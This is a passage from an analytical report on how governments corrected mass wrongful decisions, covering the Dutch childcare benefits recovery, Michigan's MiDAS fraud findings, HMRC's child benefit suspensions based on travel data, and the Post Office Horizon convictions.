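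By the end of 2025 the agency had assessed all of the more than 69,000 registrations, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a progress letter sent to parliament on 12 February.

Palmen (2025), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, explains how the full assessment calculates compensation from a parent's history. On top of compensation for the benefit itself, parents get 25% of the amount they lost, as compensation for financial harm, and €500 for distress for every half-year between the first bad news about the benefit and the agency's decision. Anyone recognised as a victim gets at least €30,000.

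Suppose the invented family first heard of its debt in January 2014 and got its decision in January 2024. For one year's benefit, it would get €9,600, plus €2,400, plus €10,000 for 20 half-years. The total of €22,000 is below the minimum, so the family would receive €30,000. With three years' benefit, the total would be €46,000. Half-years are counted until the decision, so each year the agency took added €1,000 to the calculation.

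By August 2025 the amounts for recognised parents looked like this:

| Amount | Parents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 25,936 | 61% |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,301 | 27% |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,462 | 8% |
| More than €90,000 | 1,799 | 4% |

The average payment was about €40,400. For three in five parents, the full assessment did not raise the payment above the minimum. That minimum is many times larger than any of Robodebt's fixed payments. For 44,000 parents, the average comes to about €1.8 billion in total, or 15% of the budget. The rest has to cover, among other things, further loss, the parents' debts, help from municipalities, payments to children and former partners, and the cost of running the operation.

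The full assessment had a much larger effect on who was recognised. About 13,900 parents whom the quick first check had not accepted as victims were accepted later, almost a third of everyone recognised by August 2025. Palmen attributes this to the extra time and information, and to parents having more room to tell their own story. If the government had stopped at the first check, it would have missed these parents unless they had objected and won.

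An independent committee reviewed the agency's proposed rejections. It took about two days per file and disagreed with the agency in just over 3% of cases. It did not review approvals, so it could catch wrongful rejections of victims but not mistaken payments.

Parents also contested decisions made in the recovery operation itself. By August 2025 the agency had received 18,115 formal objections, 12,951 of them against the full assessment, and had finished 9,361. It upheld 23% of the finished cases fully or partly and dismissed 33% as unfounded. Another 39% ended without a decision, for instance because the parent settled. To shorten the queue, the agency offered €5,000 to 4,979 recognised parents who had waited longest if they dropped their objection. Nearly half had accepted by August 2025, and they kept the right to claim for further loss. About 7,400 parents still had an objection open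 in February 2026.

### Why the loss committee fell behind

Further loss is harder to assess than a reclaimed benefit. If a mother lost her job 18 months after a demand for €28,800, someone has to decide whether the debt caused it, what she would have earned otherwise, and for how long. The documents may be ten years old. The Committee for Actual Damage (CWS) assessed these losses person by person.

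The committee could handle about 900 people a year, and by February 2026 about 9,000 were waiting. At that rate, the queue would have taken ten years to clear. By March, about 19,000 parents had claimed for further loss across all available routes and about 3,300 had received compensation, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 17 March. The committee would have needed more than 17 years to handle the other 15,700. The government's own estimate, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 3 July, was at least ten to twenty years. By June there were over 20,000 claims, and the government expected about 26,000 in the end.

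Under Dutch law, an applicant can go to court when an authority misses a deadline, and the judge can set a new deadline with a penalty for each day the authority is late. This works when the authority has enough staff to decide but is slow to act. However, a court order does not give a committee more assessors. It can move one parent towards the front of the queue, but everybody else then waits longer, and once thousands of parents have such orders, they cannot all be moved to the front. Parents who have a lawyer are also more likely to get an order.

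On 3 June 2026 the Council of State ruled that penalties no longer worked as an incentive in the recovery operation. It set the penalty in the case before it at zero, according to Rechtspraak (2026), a case-law bulletin from the Dutch judiciary. The right to a timely decision remained, but without its usual sanction. In the July letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, Palmen conceded that the system had not been scalable enough to help so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law.

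Not all lower courts have followed. On 27 July a district court declined to set the penalty at zero in another recovery case, because the penalty is meant to make the benefits office decide faster. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Ergin said the operation was stuck, and Palmen agreed that it was taking too long.

### Standard sums for further loss

The government had started to change its approach before the ruling. In January 2025 a committee led by Van Dam advised it to replace the various procedures for further loss with two routes that use the same list of standard sums, each for a type of event such as losing a job or having to sell a house. The parent has to make it plausible that the event happened, sometimes with documents and sometimes with only an explanation. If it happened during the benefit problems, they are presumed to have caused it.

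That presumption removes the slowest part of the work, at the price of some over-correction. Some parents would have lost the job or the house anyway. The government limits this for parents with small debts. If someone repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or if the office soon put the mistake right, the presumption applies only if at least one of the following is true:

- The office stopped the benefit while the family was still using childcare.
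- The family waited at least 12 months to get any of its entitlement back.
- The family's income was at or below subsistence level.

Other parents with small debts have to explain why a low repayment did so much damage.

One route is SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands. A parent tells their story to a volunteer "listening writer", and the foundation uses it to work out an offer. The other is MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), a government website that opened in December 2025, where parents list their losses themselves. Both aim for a settlement that the parent signs, but parents can still ask for a formal decision that they can challenge in court. CWS stopped taking new cases in late February 2026.

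Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose the foundation, SGH, over the ministry's website, MijnHerstel. The website can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes three times as long. This disappointed the ministry, which had hoped its website would handle more of the cases. The hiring experiment described earlier, in which job seekers valued a human decision-maker almost as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections, may help explain the parents' choice. Parents may also be reluctant to type their losses into a website run by the government that harmed them.

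Their choice has created a new queue. By September 2026 parents were waiting 180 days for SGH to take up their claim, according to a newspaper report that Moinat (2026) raised in the parliamentary questions *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*. SGH was finishing about 300 claims a month but needed to finish at least 675. It was short of writers, and about 1,000 parents had signed up without taking any further step.

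MijnHerstel started slowly. About 400 parents had registered by the end of 2025 and 1,069 by 1 March 2026, but only 130 had listed their losses by then. By early July, about 2,300 had registered, the website's staff had dealt with just over 500, and about 75 had signed a settlement. Some parents do not want to sign until the agency has decided their objection to the full assessment, so delays in deciding objections also delay settlements. The government now tries to settle the objection and the losses in one agreement. From September 2026, it also moved parents in the old committee's queue who had not chosen a route to MijnHerstel by default.

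Parents for whom the standard sums are too low can ask for an individual assessment, which opened in the summer of 2026. The presumption about causes does not apply there, so they must make both the cause and the amount of their losses plausible. They also give up the standard offer and cannot return to it. For example, a parent who turns down €50,000 because she believes she lost €80,000, but can document only €20,000, would end up €30,000 worse off. If she thinks €80,000 and €20,000 are the only possible results, she gains on average only if her chance of proving the full loss is above 50%. Requiring parents to give up the standard offer keeps the queue for individual assessment short, but it may also deter people with large losses and poor records.

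In the March letter, the Ministerie van Financiën promised that the routes would not change again. Earlier changes had led some parents to hold back in the hope of a better route, which is how frequent improvements can slow a compensation scheme down. But the June ruling also dealt with how the system steers parents between routes and with the role of independent advice, and by July the government was revising the arrangements again.

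Palmen warned in October that the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was at risk, according to Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). MPs heard in a debate that month that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports.

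The affected group may still grow. Former partners got €10,000 each, but in February 2026 they could not claim for further loss. In a case brought by a victim's children, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. The judgment appeared on 25 November 2026, and Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Children already receive payments under a separate scheme, but liability for their actual losses could bring thousands of new claims of the kind that overwhelmed CWS.

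### Letters that the agency could not find

To decide whether a parent was a victim, the recovery agency often had to know whether the benefits office had sent a letter ten years earlier and whether the parent had answered. The office may have been right to stop the benefit if it had asked for documents twice and got no reply, but it had wronged the parent if it had never written or had lost the answer.

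In 2020, the government modelled its recovery policy on the compensation for families caught up in the group fraud investigations. Staff had handled those families' files by hand and kept no central record of letters and replies. Officials assumed that the records of the mass letters were just as incomplete, and finding copies only from 2017 onwards seemed to confirm this.

So the agency adopted a rule that it would accept that a parent had failed to respond only if it could produce a copy of the letter. If it had no copy and the parent denied receiving the letter, it believed the parent. Parliament broadly supported this. The alternative would have required parents to prove that a letter had never arrived, which is impossible, and given the benefit of the doubt to the office that had caused the scandal.

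In the years before 2024, staff warned that the policy was very generous and that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing. One pointed out that information existed about letters sent in a certain period. Managers reaffirmed the policy or adjusted it slightly. In the summer of 2024, the agency learned that the benefits office had a record of the mass letters, the reminders and the replies, which its staff still used in their daily work.

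In February 2026, government auditors who had examined the record reported signs that the mailing process was standardised and had safeguards, and that the entries were consistent. They also checked what the database held on 130 parents whom the agency had recognised, but their assignment did not include judging whether those parents were victims.

By then the agency had finished its assessments. Even the discovery in 2024 came late, since the agency had recognised about 40,300 of the 44,000 parents by the end of that year. With a searchable record in 2020, like the one decision logs provide for AI systems, it could have checked parents' accounts from the start.

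### The dispute over 20,000 parents

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments, and on internal emails and memos. According to Hart van Nederland's summary of the story, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings, and the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

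At €30,000 each, 20,000 parents would have received at least €600 million. Recognised parents also have access to the later schemes, so the full cost would be higher.

Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. Her best argument is about how the agency decided cases. A missing reply was never in itself a ground for compensation, but it could be one reason to conclude that the office had been biased against a parent. Other reasons included the office's demands for too many documents or its refusal of the benefit over a trivial irregularity. Once an assessor had found that the office had wrongly treated a parent as unresponsive, they did not look for other signs of bias. If the postal record now undermines that finding, the parent may still have been a victim for a reason that nobody investigated. Because the agency was trying to decide cases quickly, it also did not systematically record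 the reasons for each year, so its files cannot show how many parents' compensation depended on missing letters alone.

She is less convincing about the record. In July she told parliament that it shows only that the office sent the standard letter, not whether or how people replied. Yet the March letter from the Ministerie van Financiën describes the record as also covering replies received. The record can still have gaps. A parent who answered in their own words, without the standard form, might not appear in it, and staff at tax office counters did not always register documents correctly.

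These gaps matter more if whatever made a parent's first reply go missing was likely to affect the second as well. A parent whose reply went missing should have received a reminder and could answer again. The office sent about 2.3 million first letters from 2007 to 2018, and about 2 million parents answered (counting a parent once for each year). If, to take an invented figure, 1% of replies went missing and each loss was independent, both replies would have gone missing in one in 10,000 cases, or about 200. But a parent who ignored the standard form once might well do so again, and a wrong address would affect the reminder as much as the first letter. If the same cause always affected both replies, there would be about 20,000 cases.

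Palmen herself told MPs that there was no sign of replies going missing on a large scale, and that she did not consider such losses plausible in the mass process. This supports NRC's position. But with 2 million replies, a loss rate too small to notice could still have produced thousands of real victims, who would be the people most likely to register.

The 2020 policy is easier to defend than the refusal to look again. About 34,000 parents were recognised, for at least one year, because of institutional bias. If NRC's 20,000 were all among them, the other 14,000, or about 41%, were real victims. Under the break-even condition in the first section, and leaving appeals aside, believing all 34,000 would then be better than rejecting them all if turning away a real victim is at least 1.4 times as bad as paying someone who was not one. Many people would accept that ratio, given what the scandal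 did to families. But after 2024 the government could also have used the record to tell some of these cases apart.

Palmen refuses to reassess anyone. The government promised at the start that parents would not have to repay their compensation unless they deliberately gave false information or should have known that they had no claim. She argues that new assessments would frighten people who had only just regained some security, and would take staff away from parents who are still waiting. These are good reasons not to reclaim money, but weaker reasons not to measure the error. Palmen maintains that every parent would have to go through the full assessment again, but a random sample of a few hundred could give a useful estimate, and the government could guarantee that nobody would lose money whatever the result. Some of those parents would still have to retell their story, and some would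 refuse, which would make the estimate less reliable.

The agency does use the postal record when it decides objections, and the government uses it in court. Parents whose claims succeeded in 2022 on their word alone keep the money, but the agency may now use the record against parents it rejected that year who are still waiting for a decision on an objection.

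## Fraud flags in Michigan and in British child benefit

Dutch parents had to register before the government would review their cases. Michigan's unemployment agency and Britain's tax authority instead reviewed their own decisions, including those that nobody had contested. Such an *agency-led review* can correct errors for people who never complain, but the agency that made the mistake also decides which cases to reopen and what counts as proof. Michigan's review took two years, while the British authority took weeks to restore most of the payments it had wrongly stopped.

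### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could find someone guilty of fraud without any member of staff looking at the case. A ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes the steps:

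1. MiDAS compared the wages employers had reported with what people had said when they claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant had said that the mistake was unintentional.
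4. It issued the decision, usually at night, and demanded the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collecting the money, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency's officials had written. Some of the discrepancies were also false. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and when the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the pay evenly across the weeks. This was the same income averaging that created Robodebt's debts.

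The consultants who recommended this averaging also advised the agency to have an examiner check each decision the software proposed and to make clear on the questionnaire that a reply was required, but the agency did neither.

### Why notices and deadlines failed people

Many of the people MiDAS accused had stopped claiming benefits long before. It examined claims going back to 2007, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the accused. The agency wrote to old addresses or posted messages in online accounts that former claimants no longer opened. It then treated their silence as proof of fraud, and treated the finding as final if they missed the appeal deadline.

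People who did open the letters could easily misunderstand them. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. The main notice gave the 30-day deadline for appeals without mentioning that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

Appealing on time did not always help either. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives this history.

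### What the state's review found

The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. An agency lawyer testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. That November, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automated findings broke federal rules.

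Collections continued after the fraud flags were switched off. In July 2016 the agency was taking wages from Kristen Mendyk, one of the five claimants who sued in federal court. It had sent its fraud findings to a house she had left, and when it mailed a new decision that October, the letter came back as undeliverable. A review that uses the same addresses as the original decisions can miss the same people. To settle another federal case, the state agreed to suspend all collections under the automated system and review the findings.

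The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) reports that people had appealed in 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The agency reviewed the other 62,784 and reversed roughly 44,100 fraud findings, almost nine times the number of appeals.

Several error rates are in circulation because writers have attached them to different sets of cases:

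| Rate | Cases it describes | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | Automated findings reviewed in 2016 | Just over 20,000 |
| 85% | All automated findings that nobody appealed | 40,195 |
| 47.5% | Staff-assisted findings reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 |
| 44% | All staff-assisted findings that nobody appealed | 22,589 |

The 93% figure probably refers to the 2016 cases, though this is an inference. The agency had reviewed just over 20,000 automated cases that year, and a newspaper report from that December, which Kohl cites, counted 20,000 false accusations. If the inference is right, the remaining automated cases had an error rate of about 77%. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean over 11,000 more false findings than the review reversed.

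According to the agency, most people in the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so the 85% figure does not show how many owed nothing. The agency had wrongly classified these overpayments as fraud. That error mattered a great deal because a fraud finding brought the penalty. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal lawsuit is named, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

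The reversals led to refunds of about $20.8 million. Many people got nothing back because the agency had not yet collected anything from them. The agency owed refunds in only 13% of the staff-assisted cases it had reviewed and reversed by May 2017.

### Whether to reverse the staff-assisted cases together

The agency re-examined both groups file by file. Because 85% of the automated fraud findings were wrong, it could have cancelled them all at once, and few people would object to that now. The staff-assisted findings are harder to decide. If appeals are ignored, the break-even condition in the first section implies that cancelling them all does less harm than letting them stand, provided a false fraud finding is at least 1.3 times as bad as cancelling a true one.

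That test seems easy to pass. On an overpayment of $1,000, a false finding added a penalty of $4,000. Cancelling a true finding would have cost the state that penalty, but the state could still have recovered the $1,000. The main argument against cancelling is that it would have weakened deterrence, because the agency would have let off people covered by the roughly 12,600 staff-assisted findings it upheld.

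The label "staff-assisted" also overstates the staff's independence. Staff could decide cases with the same logic trees as the software, which required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. An agency witness attributed the findings against Mendyk to an examiner, but the computer log marked them as automatic and showed steps seconds apart, between 8 pm and 1 am. Huq wrote in Psyche that the staff's 44% error rate was little better than a coin flip. That is too harsh as a measure of skill, because accusing claimants at random would be wrong far more often if fraud is rare, but the rate was still much too high to justify a fourfold penalty.

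The agency could also have reversed a narrower group of cases together. Averaged wages were the fault in 72% of the staff-assisted reversals up to May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so it was already close to a blanket reversal, carried out one file at a time. Reversing these roughly 4,900 cases as a group would have left about 1,900 errors among 9,500 cases, and at that 20% error rate, checking each file makes more sense.

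The agency's best course was probably to cancel the fraud penalties in both groups by the end of 2016, when the first results were in, and then check individually who still owed ordinary overpayments. It could have reopened the worst cases as fraud later, with proper notice.

### The Bauserman settlement

Bauserman started a class action on 9 September 2015. The state first argued that the claims were too late. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took a person's money, so the class could include only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. The state then argued that nobody could sue it for damages over a breach of the Michigan constitution, but it lost that argument in July 2022.

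This excluded people who had been without their money for longer. Someone whose wages the agency first took in 2014 could get a refund through the review but no share of the $20 million settlement the state agreed to in October 2022. The settlement also excluded everyone whose case had not gone through the fully automated process, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023).

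The lawyers and the agency compiled a list of eligible people and their losses from official records, but people on the list still had to submit a registration form and a claim form by April 2023, and apply separately for extra money if they had suffered hardship. WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that the lawyers' website received 9,989 submissions, but only a little over 3,000 people qualified. Their average share works out at under $6,700 before legal fees.

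The court gave final approval to the settlement in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Meanwhile, Kohl writes, the agency was still taking wages from some wrongly accused people who had missed the original appeal deadline.

### Flights out with no flight back

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but many don't tell HMRC. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants who seemed to have left the country, and stopped their payments at the same time.

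The evidence came from passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before a flight. These record plans to travel, and Britain does not collect border data on people leaving. A family that cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. A family that flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned, as could people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

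Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter came two years later (The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*). Simon Pilbrow flew from Heathrow to Vienna for a five-day holiday and flew back to Heathrow, but HMRC told him it had no record of his return (The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

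### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC knew about these weaknesses. The Home Office had warned that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived, so in a 2024 pilot HMRC staff first checked its Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records for signs that people still worked in the UK. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so temporary staff would replace them. At a workshop in May 2025, officials decided that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The data also covered five years of travel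 instead of the pilot's one, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

The missing payroll check, which ministers concentrated on in their answers to parliament, accounts for only part of the damage. A simpler version that HMRC later ran on every open case cleared 5,327 people, 37% of those eventually found eligible. About 9,000 eligible families would have lost their payments even with that check. PAYE does not cover the self-employed, and a parent at home with children may have no payroll record either.

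The problem was already visible in the pilot, where 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended in 2024, or 39%, turned out to be eligible. HMRC considered this a success and treated the 61% who were ineligible as a reason to suspend payments immediately. At those rates, suspending first does less harm than checking first only if cutting off an eligible family is less than about 1.6 times as bad as paying an ineligible one for the weeks a check takes.

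### From demanding proof to checking records

HMRC first put the whole burden of proof on parents. They had a month to send tickets showing when they had left and returned, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical record. A family that had never made the trip could not produce a return ticket for it. For apparent trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

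Telephone calls were the earliest warning. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% by early October. Formal complaints about child benefit did not increase. HMRC had recognised the problem by mid-October.

HMRC decided on 29 October to check payroll records for every open case, and finished the checks on 14 November. When the records showed that a parent was still employed in Britain, it restored and backdated the payments without asking the parent for anything, as a minister explained in the UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025). Other parents could now confirm by telephone that they still lived in the country, without sending documents. HMRC also wrote to people it had not heard from and gave them four more weeks.

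HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated system, suspended each payment. But the process required them to suspend payment as soon as an enquiry opened, so their involvement added little protection and did not prevent the error.

### How many families HMRC wrongly stopped

By 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave these figures in a letter to MPs (Marks (2026)). Around 61% of the suspensions had therefore hit eligible families, but the share looked very different along the way:

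| Cases closed by | Eligible | Ineligible | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

Eligible people had good reason to telephone at once, but HMRC could not close the cases of people who did not answer until the deadlines had passed. The cases closed by November therefore suggested an error rate of 92%. Michigan's early figure of 93% also fell as the review went on. The first cases an agency closes are unlikely to be representative.

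The final count could be wrong in either direction. Confirming eligibility by telephone was easy, so some of the 14,400 may have moved abroad. But the 9,300 include people who never replied, and Marks does not separate these from people against whom there was good evidence. By July, HMRC had already reversed about 300 of the findings of ineligibility after claimants asked it to reconsider.

The result was much clearer in Northern Ireland, where HMRC had opened enquiries into 826 claimants and 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. Restoring all 826 payments as soon as the problem with the land border became apparent would have wrongly paid only 82 claimants.

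### Restoring payment before checking

HMRC could also have restored all 23,794 payments in October and continued its enquiries. Restoring payments before checking them costs less than a blanket reversal when a payment turns out not to be due, because the agency can stop it again and try to recover the money.

As a rough estimate, paying 9,300 ineligible families the 2026 rate for two children, £44.95 a week, would have cost about £420,000 a week, or about £8 million from mid-October to the end of February, when HMRC had closed nearly all the cases. HMRC puts its savings from this first rollout at £60 million. In return, the roughly 11,900 eligible families still waiting at the end of October would have been paid immediately.

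Two good objections are that money paid to someone who has moved abroad is hard to recover, and that people who are still being paid have less reason to answer letters. The process HMRC introduced in March 2026 addresses the second objection by giving parents a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a decision.

Michigan's agreement to suspend collections was a weaker remedy. It stopped people from losing more money, but those who had already paid had to wait for the agency to reach their file.

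### Why the British correction was faster

| Stage | Michigan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty process began | October 2013 | August 2025 |
| An early sign of trouble | Bauserman's protest, around December 2014 | Rise in calls, early October 2025 |
| The agency stopped adding cases | August 2015 | End of October 2025 |
| The agency finished its review | August 2017 | Mid-November 2025 for payroll checks, February 2026 for nearly all cases |

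From these early signs, correction took more than two and a half years in Michigan and about six weeks for the British families whom the payroll check cleared. Press coverage and pressure from MPs helped in Britain, but HMRC also had an easier question to answer because it already held payroll records that could show whether many of these parents were still working in the country. Michigan's agency had no record of what people had intended, and the weekly wage figures it needed were in employers' files. It made progress by shifting the burden of proof, so that the claimant won if the employer did not supply the figures.

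HMRC could also identify the affected group more easily, because it had a list of everyone whose payments it had suspended. Michigan's agency gave figures of about 50,000 cases and 40,000 people in May 2017, but by August it counted almost 68,000 cases and 49,910 people. News reports still give 40,000 as the number wrongly accused. The agency upheld many of the findings, so if the reversals were spread evenly, the true figure is closer to 32,000.

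HMRC did much less to compensate people for later losses. It offered payments to those who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC cited the low total when the National Audit Office asked how claimants had fared. But only about one in 280 of the wrongly suspended families received anything, and the payments are a poor measure of how many were harmed because people had to come forward with proof.

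## Post Office convictions based on the Horizon system

Only a court or Parliament could overturn the convictions of people the British Post Office had prosecuted, whereas HMRC could restart child benefit itself and Michigan's agency could withdraw its own fraud findings. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry, estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Some of them joined a group action against the Post Office, and about a hundred won appeals, before Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions on a single day in May 2024.

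### How Horizon created false shortfalls

Postmasters run most British post offices as their own businesses, under contract to the Post Office. Horizon, supplied from 1999 by the company now called Fujitsu Services, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss and usually made the postmaster pay it.

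A bug could raise the calculated figure when no money had gone missing. Suppose a branch holds £10,000 and receives a delivery of £8,000, which the software records twice. The postmaster counts £18,000, Horizon calculates £26,000, and the branch appears to have lost £8,000. A bug of this type affected a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. Each time a member of staff pressed Enter on a frozen screen, Horizon recorded the same cash delivery again, creating a false shortfall that totalled £24,000.

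Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses and gains, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. But the Post Office kept insisting that the data was accurate.

Horizon's bugs affected different branches at different times, unlike Robodebt's averaging, which made the same error for everyone. But in every case, the Post Office assumed that the shortfall was real. To disprove this, a postmaster would have had to find out which bug had affected the branch and when, using technical records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

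### Why the courts believed the computer

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was in working order, so the prosecution had to prove that a computer was reliable only if the defence first produced some evidence of a fault.

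That rule makes sense for a traffic light, because other drivers will notice if it breaks. A bug that occasionally duplicates a transaction is much harder to notice, and postmasters could not inspect the Horizon software, just as Kronblad could not inspect Gothenburg's.

Many defendants never challenged the figures. A postmaster who could not pay a shortfall still had to submit accounts that balanced, and some recorded cash they did not have. That was a false entry even if the missing money had never existed. Prosecutors often charged both theft and false accounting. Williams has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to admit false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have meant going straight to prison. At least 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted.

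Horizon supplied evidence, and people decided whom to prosecute and convict. A Horizon prosecution involved an investigator, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a judge and sometimes a jury, which is more people than handled a Robodebt debt or a MiDAS fraud finding. These checks were much weaker than they seem, because they all relied on the same figures and most of the people involved assumed the figures were right.

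Withdrawing Horizon would have prevented new false shortfalls, but because people had made the decisions to convict, every conviction would have stood until somebody overturned it. Parliament's Act overturned convictions as a group while Horizon stayed in use, and the Post Office was still using a version of it when the Inquiry reported in 2025.

### The group action and its costs

Alan Bates, a former postmaster, led 555 claimants in a High Court action, *Bates v Post Office*. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's claim that postmasters' contracts made them liable for shortfalls unless they could prove they were not at fault. In his second main judgment, that December, he found that the first version of the Horizon software was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely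 without the postmaster's knowledge.

These findings gave all postmasters evidence that none of them could have produced alone. The action was much less successful at getting them compensation. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million a few days before the December judgment. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, writes that legal costs and litigation funders took a significant part of the money. Their share was widely reported as about £46 million, or 80%, which left around £12 million, a little over £20,000 per claimant.

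The settlement ended the claimants' right to sue, except for malicious prosecution if a court later quashed their conviction. It also required the Post Office to set up a scheme for postmasters who had not sued. When that scheme offered to cover actual losses, the claimants appeared worse off than those who had not gone to court. The claimants campaigned for equal treatment, and in March 2022 the government agreed.

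The business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that the government had by then paid £235 million through the new scheme for the 492 claimants without convictions. That is an average of about £478,000 each, and the total is four times the entire original settlement. As with Robodebt, the original settlement came before the most damaging evidence was public.

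### Appeals one at a time

Southwark Crown Court quashed the first six convictions in December 2020. On 23 April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal decided 42 cases together and quashed 39 convictions. If Horizon's figures had been essential to the prosecution, the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose the software's faults was enough to quash the conviction, and appellants did not have to identify the bug behind their shortfall. The court upheld the other three convictions because those cases had not depended on Horizon.

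After that, progress slowed. Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage* put the total number of quashed convictions at fewer than 100 when Parliament was considering the bill in 2024, so courts had quashed fewer than 55 more in nearly three years. At that pace, quashing the remaining 900 or so would have taken more than 45 years. The Inquiry later counted 111 people in the compensation scheme for those whose convictions had been quashed by the courts.

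The Inquiry notes that only a small proportion of those convicted had appealed. Court capacity was not the main limit, since one hearing had dealt with 42 people. If all the convictions were wrong, appeals corrected about 11% of them by the first section's formula. That is well above the 4% in the worked example, but it followed a High Court ruling against the software and a Court of Appeal case in which 93% of the appellants won.

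### Why people with strong cases did not appeal

A high chance of winning an appeal helps only people who know about it and can bear to go through the process. The Inquiry's evidence suggests several reasons why many people might not have appealed, although the Inquiry did not ask all of them.

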